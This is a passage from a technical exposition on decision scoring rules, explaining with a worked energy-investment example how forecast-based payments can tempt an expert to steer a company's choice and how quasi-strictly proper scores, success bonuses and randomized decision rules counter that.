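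With a baseline of 0.3, Cara would have no reason to steer, because she expects 0.082 from honesty and only 0.028 from getting the company to build wind. But if wind's chance of success were 0.1, steering would earn her 0.444. Even if the company lowered the baseline, some small chances of success would still fall below it unless the baseline were 0. At 0 the falling stretch disappears, and the score becomes one of those Othman and Sandholm use to remove the gain from steering.

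### Where the company can switch actions

The proof of Theorem 5 used a single curve T for both actions. A company might instead pay differently for each technology, perhaps doubling the pay for solar forecasts because it cares more about solar. An expert who thinks wind is slightly better would then have a reason to overstate solar a little and collect the higher rate.

Theorem 2 gives the general condition. A boundary between two actions is a set of reports at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the company from one action to the other. At a boundary, a quasi-strictly proper rule must give an honest expert the same expected pay for either action. If solar paid more there, an expert whose honest report fell just on the wind side could switch the company to solar with a tiny misreport. The penalty for so small an error would be close to zero, so the misreport would raise the expert's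 expected pay.

Under argmax, the boundary between choosing solar and choosing wind consists of every report that gives them equal probabilities, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two actions must therefore give the same score at each probability, so one curve is enough for both.

An expert can also decide an exact tie without losing expected pay. Suppose an expert believes each technology has a 0.5 chance of success, and the company's rule is to build solar when the forecasts tie. By reporting 0.4 for solar and 0.5 for wind, the expert gets the company to build wind and expects the same pay. The chance of success doesn't change either, but the company may have had another reason to favor solar, such as land it already owned. Chen and Kash note that Othman and Sandholm's own scoring rule violates their original definition of quasi-strict properness in this case, because the definition did not allow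 for ties. Chen and Kash's version allows for them, since the expert's forecast for wind is still true.

Theorem 3 adds the assumption that the payments vary continuously with the report. Suppose the company switches between solar and wind at a report of 0.7 for solar and 0.3 for wind. Because the payments are continuous, success pays practically the same amount f on both sides of the boundary, and failure pays practically the same amount g. By Theorem 2, the two expected payments must be equal:

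0.7f + 0.3g = 0.3f + 0.7g.

This requires f = g, which means the expert is paid the same whether or not the plant succeeds. But if a score makes honesty about the chosen action strictly best, f = g can hold for at most one forecast per action, because f − g is the slope of T and a strictly convex curve is flat at no more than one point. Such isolated forecasts cannot form a boundary, so with continuous payments the company can switch actions only where their success probabilities are equal.

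Argmax meets this condition. A policy of building solar unless wind is at least 0.1 better does not, although it might be sensible for a company that already has solar engineers. That policy would need payments that jump when the choice changes. Such jumps can work, as they do with Chen and Kash's rule of picking the action whose probability is farthest from 0.5. Under that rule, the report (0.7, 0.3) is a tie. The quadratic score pays 0.91 for success and 0.51 for failure if the company builds solar, and 0.51 for success and 0.91 for failure if it builds wind. The payments jump, but the expected pay is 0.79 for both choices.

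### The perfect record of a steering expert

The only false number in Cara's steering report is the 0.2 for solar, and it is why the company did not build solar. Her forecast for wind, the one the company will check, is true. Boeken and colleagues would call her report observationally correct, because it is right about every action the company might take after reading it. It is not counterfactually correct, because it is wrong about solar, which the report leads the company to reject.

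Suppose the company faces a hundred separate decisions like this one, each with one action at 0.5 and another at 0.25. The table compares an honest expert with one who steers every time.

| | Honest expert | Steering expert |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the action taken | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average number of successes | 50 | 25 |
| Calibration of the checked forecasts | Perfect | Perfect |
| Average quadratic score | 0.75 | 0.8125 |

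A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 0.25 happen about a quarter of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Both experts pass this test, and a thousand more decisions would not distinguish them. The company can therefore trust the probability forecast for the action it took, but calibration is no evidence that the action was the right one.

The steering expert also does better on other common measures. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of probabilistic forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Sharp forecasts concentrate probability on few outcomes, so a forecast of 0.25 is sharper than one of 0.5. If the company ranked its experts by sharpness or average score, it would promote the one who had halved its successes.

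The company could count successes instead, but a low count may only mean that an expert was asked about bad options. The steering expert's reports are consistent with this explanation. The expert gave the alternative to each 0.25 action only a 0.2 chance of success, so the company appeared to take the best available action every time. The comparison in the table would expose the steering only if the company knew that both experts had faced equally good options.

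Forecasters know that scores are hard to compare across questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such comparisons confuse skill with how predictable the events were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a similar problem on ForecastBench, a benchmark that ranks people and language models by their forecasts. Plain Brier scores stopped working as a ranking when forecasters answered different questions, so the institute began adjusting them for question difficulty.

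A perfect adjustment would remove Cara's gain, because she would no longer earn extra for an easy question. But she would then expect the same score from an honest forecast about either plant, so she would have no reason to guide the company to the better one. The company would also have to estimate how unpredictable the outcome was, which is difficult for an investment it makes only once.

Accurate forecasts can lead to harmful decisions even when nobody is trying to manipulate anything. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients. The hospital uses a statistical model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with the better outlook. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients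 with fast-growing tumors, but these tumors also respond best to radiotherapy. The hospital withholds treatment from patients whom radiotherapy would have helped, and they die sooner, so the model separates long from short survivors even better than before.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model of this kind is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has been useless for their decisions. The same predictions can match the outcomes in both periods only if the outcomes have not changed. This result applies to models that give one probability per patient, without predicting the outcome under each treatment. Conditional forecasts can stay calibrated and still improve decisions, as the honest expert's do, but the steering expert's forecasts are equally well calibrated.

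To expose the steering expert, the company would have to take some of the actions it would normally reject because of the forecasts. If it did so in ten of the hundred cases, it could expect about five successes where the expert had forecast two.

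## The honesty that survives: truth about the action taken

Testing rejected actions is an expensive way to catch an expert who steers the decision. The company can instead change the payments so that steering loses the expert money, if it gives up on reliable forecasts for the actions it does not take. Othman and Sandholm showed that a small change to the quadratic score is enough. If the company deducts 1 from the score whenever the plant it builds fails, an expert who maximizes expected pay will direct it to the better plant and report that plant's true probability of success.

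### The exact definition

Othman and Sandholm called such scoring rules quasi-strictly proper. Chen and Kash corrected the definition in 2011. In their version, a scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper for a decision rule if, whatever the expert believes,

- no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and
- every report that gives a false forecast for the action it leads to has a lower expected score than the honest one.

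Forecasts for untaken actions may be false, as long as the lie does not pay.

The correction concerns ties. In the earlier example, an expert who gives both technologies a 0.5 chance can understate solar's chance to get wind built and lose nothing. The 2010 definition required such a lie to lower the expert's expected pay, but no scoring rule can ensure that under argmax. The corrected definition applies only to the forecast for the action chosen after the false report, which here is the true forecast for wind.

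Neither condition mentions the best action, but under argmax the expert still has a strict incentive to get it chosen, because the truthful expected score, T(p), must rise with p (Theorem 5). *Joint Scoring Rules* extends the definition to several forecasters and explicitly requires that the best action be chosen. It avoids ties by assuming that the decision maker has a tie-breaking procedure and so never regards two actions as equally good.

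### Theorem 7: two conditions on the payments

Theorem 7 of the 2010 paper gives a recipe for scores of this kind. The company pays f(r) for success and g(r) for failure, where r is the forecast for the action it takes, and both formulas are smooth enough to differentiate. For every probability p between 0 and 1, they must satisfy

- f(p) > g(p)
- f′(p)/g′(p) = (p − 1)/p.

The condition on the slopes makes the expert honest about the action taken. With belief p and report r, the expert expects p f(r) + (1 − p) g(r). If this is highest at r = p, its slope there must be zero, so

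p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0,

which rearranges to the condition in the theorem. At a forecast of 0.25, for example, the ratio is −3. If the expert raises the forecast slightly, the payment for success must rise three times as fast as the payment for failure falls, because failure is three times as likely.

The condition f(p) > g(p) removes the gain from steering. The slope of T is f(p) − g(p) plus the expression that the other condition sets to zero, so T rises wherever the reward for success exceeds the reward for failure.

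Chen and Kash noticed that the proof also relies on a condition the theorem does not state. A slope of zero can mark the bottom of a valley as well as the top of a hill. Take the payments f(r) = 3 − 2r + r² and g(r) = r², which satisfy both conditions. The expert's expected pay is

3p − p² + (r − p)²,

so the truth is the worst possible report, and every error earns a reward. The missing condition amounts to requiring that the payment for success rise with the forecast. The payment for failure then falls, and the expert's expected pay climbs as r approaches p from below and drops once r passes it.

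### The score that Othman and Sandholm proposed

Their example is

- f(r) = 2r − r² for success
- g(r) = −r² for failure.

The difference f − g is 2r, which is positive for every forecast above 0. The slopes are 2 − 2r and −2r, and their ratio is (r − 1)/r, as the theorem requires. An expert who reports r for an action whose true probability is p expects

p(2r − r²) − (1 − p)r² = 2pr − r² = p² − (r − p)².

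The term p² is the reward for getting the company to take an action that is likely to succeed, and (r − p)² is the usual penalty for error. An expert can earn the most by getting the best action chosen and telling the truth about it, which makes p² as large as possible and the penalty zero.

Cara, the expert who gained by steering under the ordinary quadratic score, believes solar would succeed with probability 0.5 and wind with probability 0.25. The table gives her pay under the new score for the same three reports.

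| Report (solar, wind) | Company builds | Pay if it succeeds | Pay if it fails | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 (honest) | Solar | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | Wind | 0.4375 | −0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5, 0.51 | Wind | 0.7599 | −0.2601 | −0.0051 |

Understating solar used to raise Cara's expected score from 0.75 to 0.8125, but now it costs her three quarters of her expected pay. Overstating wind is worse, because she loses 0.1875 by getting the weaker plant built and about 0.07 more for the false forecast. If she overstates wind by as little as possible, reporting just above 0.5, her expected pay is almost zero.

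### A bonus for success

The ordinary quadratic score pays 2r − r² for success and 1 − r² for failure. Othman and Sandholm's score is the same except that it pays 1 less for failure. If the company prefers not to charge the expert for failures, it can add 1 to both payments. The result is the ordinary quadratic score plus a bonus of 1 for success. It always pays between 0 and 2 and gives the expert the same incentives as Othman and Sandholm's score.

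The bonus depends only on the outcome, so it leaves the penalty for a false forecast unchanged. A bonus of b adds bp to the truthful expected score T, which raises its slope by b at every point. For the quadratic score, the slope is 2p − 1, which has a minimum of −1 at p = 0. A bonus of 1 raises the slope to 2p, so T increases as p goes from 0 to 1.

A smaller bonus sometimes works. Steering lowers Cara's chance of collecting the bonus by 0.25 and raises her ordinary quadratic score by 0.0625, so any bonus above 0.25 would keep her honest. The expert who advises on three drugs with success probabilities of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 would need a bonus above 0.8. The company can't see these probabilities when it sets the payments, and the necessary bonus approaches 1 as they approach 0. The bonus also has to grow with the rest of the pay, so if the quadratic score is worth $1,000 per point, the company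 needs a bonus of $1,000.

The same repair works for any strictly proper score whose T has a finite slope at p = 0. The spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²), also has a slope of −1 there and needs a bonus of 1. The logarithmic score can't be fully repaired this way. The slope of its T is ln(p/(1 − p)), which falls without limit as p approaches 0, so the curve still falls near p = 0 however large the bonus.

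The remaining problem can be tiny in practice. With natural logarithms and a bonus of 5, the curve falls only for probabilities below about 0.007, and the expert can gain by steering the company only if the best action has less than about a 1.8% chance of success. If that chance is 1%, the expert could gain about 0.006 by getting the company to take an action certain to fail. A company that would never consider such poor options could use this score safely.

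### Shares in the project

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe payments like these as a sale of shares in the decision maker's project. Suppose a share pays 1 if the plant succeeds and nothing if it fails. Under Othman and Sandholm's score, an expert who reports r in effect buys 2r shares for a total price of r². The price of each additional sliver of a share starts near zero and rises steadily, reaching a rate of 1 per share at two shares. A sensible expert who believes the plant will succeed with probability p values a share at p on average, so they stop buying when the price reaches p, at 2p shares. The size of the purchase therefore reveals the expert's belief.

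When there are two outcomes and the decision maker has no private evidence, one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples equals half of this score plus a constant. They prove that the price schedule can't depend on the action, just as the same curve T has to be used for both solar and wind.

Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler scheme, which is to offer an expert a fixed percentage of the profit and ask which action to take. If an action succeeds with probability p, an expert who receives 10% of the value of a success expects 0.1p times that value, and so will recommend the best action. But the pay does not depend on the forecast, so the expert has no reason to work out whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To learn the probability as well, the company has to let the expert choose how many shares to buy, at rising prices.

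In these terms, the ordinary quadratic score went wrong because it gives the expert 2r − 1 shares, which is negative for any forecast below 0.5. When Cara steered the company to wind with a forecast of 0.25, she was betting against the plant it would build, since she would receive 0.9375 if it failed and only 0.4375 if it succeeded. A success bonus of 1 adds one share to every position, so no forecast pays the expert more for failure than for success.

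That also matters if the expert can affect the result after giving the forecast. Chen and Kash mention earlier work on this problem by Shi, Conitzer and Guo. For example, a company's employees may be able to delay a product launch while trading in a market on the launch date. With the bonus, an expert who helps to run the plant has no financial reason to sabotage it.

However, the expert's reward depends on what the company records as a success. *Joint Scoring Rules* warns that paying for good outcomes can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or its ability to report honestly. Suppose the company counts a plant as a success if its managers report a profit in the first year, and the wind project's managers are better at hiding losses. The expert would then recommend wind even if solar were more likely to make money. An expert under the ordinary quadratic score might exploit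 the same weakness, but the bonus gives the expert a direct reason to want a recorded success.

### What the company can use

Under a quasi-strictly proper score, the company takes the action that the expert considers best and learns how likely that action is to succeed. Chen and colleagues note that the forecast helps a decision maker plan for the effects of the action. If solar has a 0.6 chance of success, the company can plan for a 0.4 chance of a loss by deciding how much cash to keep in reserve.

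The company can also use the forecast to decide whether to build at all, but then it must pay for advice not to build. Suppose it builds only if the best forecast is at least 0.5, uses Othman and Sandholm's score, and pays nothing if it doesn't build. An expert whose true forecast for the best plant is 0.3 earns nothing by reporting it. By reporting 0.5 instead, the expert gets the plant built and expects to earn 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05. The company can prevent this by paying a flat 0.25 when it doesn't build, which equals T(0.5), the expected pay of an honest expert at the threshold. An expert whose belief is below 0.5 then expects to earn the most by advising against building.

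For the actions it doesn't take, the company learns only an upper limit on the chance the expert assigns. If the expert wants the highest pay and the company builds solar at a forecast of 0.6, the expert must believe that wind has at most a 0.6 chance, because otherwise the expert could have earned more by getting wind built. The wind forecast itself adds no reliable information, so the company can't tell how much better the expert thinks solar is.

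The company can therefore ask for less without losing anything the payments guarantee. Chen and colleagues propose that a single expert recommend an action and forecast only that action's outcome. They call the scoring rule strictly proper in this case, because the expert no longer submits any forecasts that could be false without reducing the expert's payment. Asking for less doesn't give the company more information, but it removes numbers that the company might mistake for tested advice.

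If the chosen action later becomes impossible, the company can ask again about the remaining ones and pay by the same score, provided there is enough time and the expert is still available. The original report is more useful as a fallback plan if the expert knew from the start that the company might need one. Suppose that in the earlier example, with solar at 0.6, wind at 0.5 and hydropower at 0.4, everyone knows there is a 5% chance that the government will refuse the solar permit, whatever the expert reports. The company would then take the next-best action in the same report and pay for that forecast instead. This gives the expert a small incentive to be honest about wind, where before there was none. Reporting 0.2 for wind would lower the expert's expected payment by 0.05 × (0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.0045, because the company might build the hydropower plant when wind was better.

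### How much it costs to change the choice

With a quasi-strictly proper score, steering the decision to a worse action always lowers the expert's expected pay, but the loss may be very small. If solar has a 0.50 chance of success and wind 0.49, an honest expert expects a score of 0.25. An expert who understates solar and tells the truth about wind expects 0.49² = 0.2401, which is 0.0099 less. At $1,000 per point, the difference is $9.90, so a turbine supplier could change the decision with a $10 bribe. The company's chance of success would fall by one percentage point, which would cost it $100,000 on average if a success is worth $10 million.

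In general, steering from an action with probability p₁ to a worse one with probability p₂ costs the expert

p₁² − p₂² = (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂).

The protection is therefore weakest when every action is unlikely to succeed. Steering the company from an action with a 0.05 chance of success to one with a 0.04 chance also lowers its chance of success by one percentage point, but it costs the expert only 0.0009, or 90 cents.

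The company can buy more protection against bribes by paying a larger success bonus than it needs for quasi-strict properness. With an extra bonus of $1,000, the expert loses at least another $10 for every percentage point by which steering lowers the company's chance of success. A $10 bribe then can't lower that chance by more than one percentage point, however low the probabilities are. But the company has to pay the extra $1,000 whenever the plant succeeds.

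*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier's study of experts with a stake in the decision, also finds that misreporting is most tempting where the decision maker is almost indifferent between two choices, so a wrong choice does little damage. Boutilier limits the damage further with scores whose convex curves bend sharply near those points, which increases the penalty for a false forecast. This works in Boutilier's model because every decision leads to a test of the same forecast. At the energy company, an expert who steers the choice lies only about the plant that goes unbuilt, so the false forecast is never tested. The only deterrent is that the expert can expect less pay if a less promising plant is built.

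Boutilier's treatment of known stakes does carry over. If the company knows that its expert will receive $10 from a supplier for every wind plant, it can deduct $10 from the expert's pay whenever it builds one. The two amounts cancel, so the original score again determines what the expert prefers. If the company knows each such stake only to within a range of width d, Boutilier shows that the expert can gain at most 2d by lying. The limit falls to d if the company always bases its deduction on the same point in each range, such as the bottom. A secret bribe may fall outside the range.

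Larger payments make bribery more expensive, but they can also distort the forecast if the expert dislikes risk. Suppose Cara believes 0.5 for solar, and her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth. If her savings are worth 10 points of the score, she does best by reporting about 0.48. If they are worth only 1 point, she reports about 0.36, because she buys fewer shares when she is afraid of losing money. Chen and colleagues argue that ignoring risk aversion is reasonable when the expert's possible reward is fairly small.

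Risk aversion affects the choice of action less than it affects the forecast. In both cases Cara still wants the company to build solar. However many shares she buys, success leaves her at least as well off as failure, so she prefers the plant that is more likely to succeed. The company may therefore choose the right plant but get a forecast that is too low.

### Can the company rely on a preference for truth?

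The expert isn't paid for accurate forecasts about untaken actions, so the accuracy of those forecasts depends on the expert's other motives. In the doctoral thesis *Prediction Markets*, Ruberry (2013) suggests that strict properness may be unnecessary in practice because traders may be altruistic. If so, a decision maker could often just take the best action without worrying about the missing incentive. Ruberry offers this as a possibility for future research, but elsewhere in the thesis writes that methods without strict properness "have some serious explaining to do".

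The suggestion is plausible for an expert with no outside interests, since even a slight dislike of lying is then enough. But the company can't tell from the results whether its expert is like this. It would need another reason to trust the expert, such as the expert's reputation or a record on questions where the company could check every answer.

Even a sincere expert may know little about the actions not taken. Suppose an expert is sure that solar has a 0.6 chance, but knows only that wind's chance is either 0.2 or 0.5, with equal probability. Research would reveal which, but the expert's expected score is 0.36 with or without it. Without the research, the honest forecast for wind is 0.35, and the company doesn't know whether solar is ahead by 0.4 or by 0.1.

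If wind's chance were either 0.2 or 0.8, the same research would be worth doing. Half the time it would lead the company to build wind. The company's chance of success would rise from 0.6 to 0.7, and the expert's expected pay from 0.36 to (0.64 + 0.36)/2 = 0.50. The score also rewards research that makes the solar forecast more precise. If solar's chance were either 0.4 or 0.8 and wind's were 0.2, learning which would raise the expert's expected pay from 0.36 to 0.40, although the company would build solar in either case.

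The score therefore rewards the expert for investigating anything that might change the decision or improve the forecast for the action taken. If the company also wants to know how close the runner-up is, it has to pay for that research separately, for example by the hour.

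## How far the impossibility reaches: results of 2011 to 2014

Othman and Sandholm's theorem applies to a company whose choice is fully determined by the expert's report. They left open what happens when the company chooses partly by chance and so sometimes builds the plant with the worse forecast. Chen and Kash answered most of this in 2011 by describing every proper payment rule for every decision rule, random or not.

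### One surface for the whole report

Under a randomized decision rule, a report r leads to a lottery over the actions. Let Dᵢ(r) be the chance that the company takes action i after receiving r. For example, a company might build the plant with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If action i pays the expert fᵢ(r) for success and gᵢ(r) for failure, an expert with belief p expects

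V(p, r) = Σᵢ Dᵢ(r) [pᵢ fᵢ(r) + (1 − pᵢ) gᵢ(r)].

For a single event, the expected pay from each report was a straight line, and the truthful expected score T was the upper edge of all the lines. With two actions, the expected pay from each report is a plane above the square of possible beliefs. If the payments are proper, the honest expert's expected pay, G(p), is the upper surface of all the planes, so it is convex.

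The plane for a report r slopes in the wind direction only if the company might build wind. If an expert's belief about wind rises by 0.1, the report's value changes by 0.1 × D_wind × (f_wind − g_wind), which is zero when D_wind is zero.

Theorem 4.1 of Chen and Kash turns this into a complete description. Let Gᵢ(r) be the slope of G in the forecast for action i. A payment rule is proper for the decision rule D exactly when it comes from a convex function G of the whole report, and

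- Gᵢ(r) = 0 whenever Dᵢ(r) = 0.

With two outcomes, the simplest payments of this kind are

- for failure: G(r) − Σⱼ rⱼ Gⱼ(r)
- for success of action i: the same amount plus Gᵢ(r)/Dᵢ(r).

The company may also add sums that depend on the report and the action taken, if they average to zero over the lottery. What it promises to pay for an action that has no chance of being chosen doesn't matter. Where the surface has a crease, several planes touch it, and the company can use any that meets the condition on slopes. The payments are strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex.

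The condition on slopes has no counterpart in the older theory of scoring rules. A constant G always satisfies it, so every decision rule has at least one proper payment rule, a flat fee. The difficulty is finding a strictly convex G that satisfies it.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) rederives the theorem from a more general one that also covers auctions. The proof assumes only that the value of each report is a linear function of the person's private information, plus a constant. In an auction, G is the honest buyer's expected gain, and its slope in the buyer's value for an item is the chance of receiving that item. A buyer with no chance of getting a painting gains nothing by valuing it more highly, so the auctioneer cannot give that buyer a strict reason to reveal the value. Likewise, a decision maker cannot give a forecaster a strict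 reason to reveal their true forecast for an action that will not be taken.

Their version also allows gaps between the possible beliefs, for instance because everyone thinks in whole percentages. That restriction would not help the energy company, because Ada's and Ben's beliefs are already whole percentages. It would help more to know of a link between the two probabilities, for instance that they must add up to 1 because the government will subsidize exactly one of the technologies. An honest solar forecast would then determine the wind forecast, and two experts could not disagree about wind without also disagreeing about solar.

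### Why argmax flattens the surface

Chen and Kash recover Othman and Sandholm's score by taking G to be the square of the largest forecast. Ben's honest report is 0.6 for solar and 0.2 for wind, so G is 0.36. Its slope is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in the solar forecast and zero in the wind forecast. The company builds solar for certain, so Ben scores 0.36 − 0.6 × 1.2 = −0.36 if it fails and 1.2 more, or 0.84, if it succeeds. These equal −r² and 2r − r² at r = 0.6.

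This surface consists of two curved sheets that meet in a crease along the diagonal of the square, where the forecasts are equal. Where the solar forecast is higher, the surface rises with the solar forecast and does not change with the wind forecast. With solar at 0.6, for example, G stays at 0.36 as wind goes from 0 to 0.6, then starts to climb.

This surface is level from Ben's belief, (0.6, 0.2), to Ada's, (0.6, 0.5), whereas a strictly convex surface would have to dip between them.

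Another choice of G would not help. Under argmax, wind is never chosen on solar's side of the diagonal, so the theorem requires G's slope in the wind direction to be zero everywhere on that side. Any such G is constant along the line from Ben to Ada, which is the geometric form of the tie between them in the elementary proof.

### Lotteries that leave an action out

A decision rule with full support gives every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the report. The condition on slopes then never applies, and the company can use any strictly convex G, such as the sum of the squared forecasts. Every decision rule with full support therefore has a strictly proper payment rule (Chen and Kash, Corollary 5.1).

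Corollary 5.2 gives a large class of rules that have none. It covers any decision rule for which two different reports

- lead to the same lottery,
- leave at least one action out of it, and
- agree about every action that is in it.

Argmax belongs to this class, and so do many rules that involve chance. Suppose the expert's honest forecasts are 0.6 for solar, 0.5 for wind and 0.4 for hydropower, and the company tosses a coin between the two plants with the best forecasts. If the expert lowers the hydropower forecast to 0.2, the company still tosses the coin between solar and wind. Adding randomness therefore does not guarantee honest forecasts for an action that stays off the shortlist.

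The weaker guarantee from the previous section still holds, however. Chen and Kash show how to build quasi-strictly proper payments for shortlists as well as single choices. In this example, the company can apply Othman and Sandholm's score to whichever plant the coin selects. An honest expert then expects a score of half of 0.6² + 0.5², or 0.305. The expert does best by getting the two most promising plants onto the list and telling the truth about both, but can report any forecast for hydropower that keeps it off the list.

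The two corollaries do not cover decision rules that sometimes leave out an action but never produce a pair of reports like those in Corollary 5.2. Chen and Kash give an example in which each action's chance of being chosen is proportional to its forecast. Ben's forecasts of 0.6 for solar and 0.2 for wind give solar a chance of 3/4 and wind a chance of 1/4. As long as the solar forecast is above zero, the company rules out wind only if the wind forecast is zero.

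This rule has a strictly proper payment rule, again based on the sum of the squared forecasts. When Ben reports honestly, the payment is 1.2 if the plant succeeds and −0.4 if it fails, whichever plant the company builds, so he expects 0.40. If he reports 0 for wind to keep it from being tested, the company builds solar for certain and he expects only 0.36. The condition on slopes holds because r² has zero slope at r = 0, the only forecast at which the rule gives an action no chance of being chosen.

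Chen and Kash did not know which other rules in the gap allow strict properness. They listed the question as Open Problem 1.

### How rare the exceptions are

In 2014, Chen and colleagues showed that such exceptions cover at most a thin set of reports. Their argument uses two experts who disagree only about an action that both their honest reports leave out. Unlike Corollary 5.2, it does not require the two reports to lead to the same lottery.

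Suppose the company never builds the hydropower plant when that plant has the lowest of the three forecasts, but uses the hydropower forecast to set the odds between the other two plants. With solar at 0.6 and wind at 0.5, it builds solar with probability 0.5 plus the hydropower forecast. That probability is 0.9 if the hydropower forecast is 0.4, and 0.7 if it is 0.2. The lotteries differ, so Corollary 5.2 does not apply. But the company would not build hydropower after either report, so two experts who disagree only about hydropower are in the same position as Ada and Ben.

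Theorem 4.3 of the 2014 paper shows that if a decision rule has strictly proper payments for a single expert, the reports for which the rule gives some action zero probability form a nowhere dense set. Every region of possible reports, however small, therefore contains a smaller region where the rule gives every action a positive probability.

The published proof wrongly assumes that if the exceptional reports are close enough together, two of them will differ only in the forecast for an action that both leave out. A convexity argument fills this gap. If reports that leave out wind came arbitrarily close to every point in some region, G would have zero slope in the wind direction arbitrarily close to every point there. A convex function with that property is constant in the wind direction throughout the region, so it isn't strictly convex.

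A small example shows how an exception can work. Suppose the company tosses a fair coin between solar and wind, except that it always builds solar if the wind forecast is exactly 0.5. It pays as follows:

- after a coin toss, twice the ordinary quadratic score for the plant it builds
- without a coin toss, the ordinary quadratic score for solar plus 0.75.

The quadratic score for a forecast of 0.5 is 0.75 whether the plant succeeds or fails. The company knows what that forecast would earn, so it can pay the amount without building the wind plant. In both cases, an expert with beliefs p₁ and p₂ who reports r₁ and r₂ expects

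T(p₁) − (r₁ − p₁)² + T(p₂) − (r₂ − p₂)².

Only the honest report makes both penalties zero. If Ben reports honestly, he expects 0.76 + 0.84 = 1.60. If he reports 0.5 for wind to avoid the test, he expects 0.76 + 0.75 = 1.51. This agrees with the theorem, because T is lowest at 0.5 and so its slope there is zero.

The exception is of little use to the company, which would like to exclude wind for a whole range of low forecasts. Theorem 4.3 rules this out. Chen and colleagues also doubt that the freedom to avoid some actions will matter in practice.

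Their Theorem 4.4 shows that strictly proper payments exist for a single expert if and only if there is a strictly convex G that has zero slope in the forecast for each action a report leaves out. This is the same condition as in 2011, and it does not fully settle Open Problem 1 because it gives no way to tell from an unusual decision rule alone whether a suitable G exists.

Strict properness for a market requires full support, without exception (Theorem 4.1 of the 2014 paper). The company applies its decision rule to the market's final forecast, which may differ from a given trader's. Suppose Ben trades early and reports 0.2 for wind, and a later trader changes the forecast to 0.5. Under the coin-toss rule, the company then builds solar for certain and never checks Ben's forecast for wind. The exception was harmless only because the expert being paid was the one whose report ruled out wind.

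### Dividing the score by the chance

For any decision rule with full support, Chen and colleagues give a simple recipe in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The company takes an ordinary strictly proper score for the forecast about the action it takes and divides it by the chance that action had. An action with chance d then contributes

d × (score / d) = score

to the expert's expected pay. On average, the expert earns the sum of the ordinary scores for all the forecasts, as if the company were going to take every action and check them all. The overworked teaching assistant can do the same by marking one question at random and, if that question had a one in ten chance of selection, counting its mark ten times.

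Suppose the company builds the plant that has the better forecast with probability 0.9 and the other plant with probability 0.1. Suppose also that Ben reports honestly and is paid according to the quadratic score.

| Plant built | Chance | Pay if it succeeds | Pay if it fails | Contribution to expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0.9 | 0.84 / 0.9 = 0.93 | 0.64 / 0.9 = 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Wind | 0.1 | 0.36 / 0.1 = 3.6 | 0.96 / 0.1 = 9.6 | 0.84 |

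If Ben copies Ada's wind forecast of 0.5, the forecast pays him 7.5 whatever happens and contributes only 0.75. He loses 0.09, the same amount he would lose if the company were certain to test wind. The proof of the 2010 theorem no longer works, because Ada and Ben now face a gamble that depends partly on wind, and they disagree about its value.

Othman and Sandholm had remarked that giving every action a small chance of being chosen does not help. That is true if the company keeps the ordinary quadratic score. Cara, who believes 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for wind, expects a score of about 0.756 from honesty under the same lottery. If she understates solar as 0.2, the company builds wind nine times out of ten, and her expected score rises to about 0.797. The one in ten chance of a penalty for the false solar forecast is too small to offset what she gains by steering the company toward wind.

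Dividing the score by the chance that the company would choose that action restores the full penalty for a false forecast and removes the gain from steering the choice. Cara now expects 1.5625 from an honest report and 1.4725 from the same lie. Making wind more likely earns her nothing, because the company reduces the score for wind in the same proportion. Even with a symmetric score, her expected pay now depends only on the accuracy of her forecasts.

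Because of this independence, the company also doesn't need to settle on a decision rule in advance. Chen and colleagues point out that it can choose any lottery that includes every action after reading the report. The expert only needs to believe that the company will do this and will divide the score by the chance the lottery gave to the chosen action.

With a single expert, the company does not even need to divide by the chance if it uses Othman and Sandholm's own score, which has a built-in reward for success. Under the 0.9 and 0.1 lottery, an expert earns the most by getting the better plant the larger chance and telling the truth about both plants, because the company might test either forecast. But the incentive to tell the truth about the worse plant is weak. Ben loses only 0.009 by copying Ada's wind forecast, a tenth of what he loses when the company divides by the chance.

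### What randomizing costs

The company must sometimes take an action it has just learned is worse. If it gives wind a 10% chance after Ben's report, its chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.56. At $10 million for a success, this costs $400,000 on average. With many actions on the list, the lottery may even select the worst one. Before it asks for forecasts, the company can remove an action that would be unacceptable, but then it gets no forecast for that action.

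The company can reduce the loss by making the bad action very unlikely. The table shows the effect on the company and on Ben, using the quadratic score divided by the chance of the chosen action, at $1,000 per point.

| Chance of building wind | Company's chance of success | Ben's average pay | Ben's pay if wind is built and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | $1,600 | $9,600 |
| 1% | 0.596 | $1,600 | $96,000 |
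| 0.1% | 0.5996 | $1,600 | $960,000 |

Ben's average pay stays the same, but more and more of his reward for the wind forecast comes from an event that almost never happens. An expert who dislikes risk may value a one in a thousand chance of a fortune at much less than its average payout. For markets, Chen and colleagues prove that the decision maker's worst-case loss has no upper limit if the chance of choosing some action can be arbitrarily close to zero.

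They also work out how small the chances can be on a given budget. The smallest chance the company can afford to give an action is the largest ordinary payment it might owe for that action (the payment before it is divided by the action's chance) divided by the budget. With a budget of $20,000, Ben's report requires at least a 4.2% chance for solar, where the largest ordinary payment is $840, and at least 4.8% for wind, where it is $960. The company can give the remaining 91% to solar, which leaves it with a 0.581 chance of success. If the minimum chances add up to more than 100%, as they would here with a budget below $1,800, the company can't afford any lottery.

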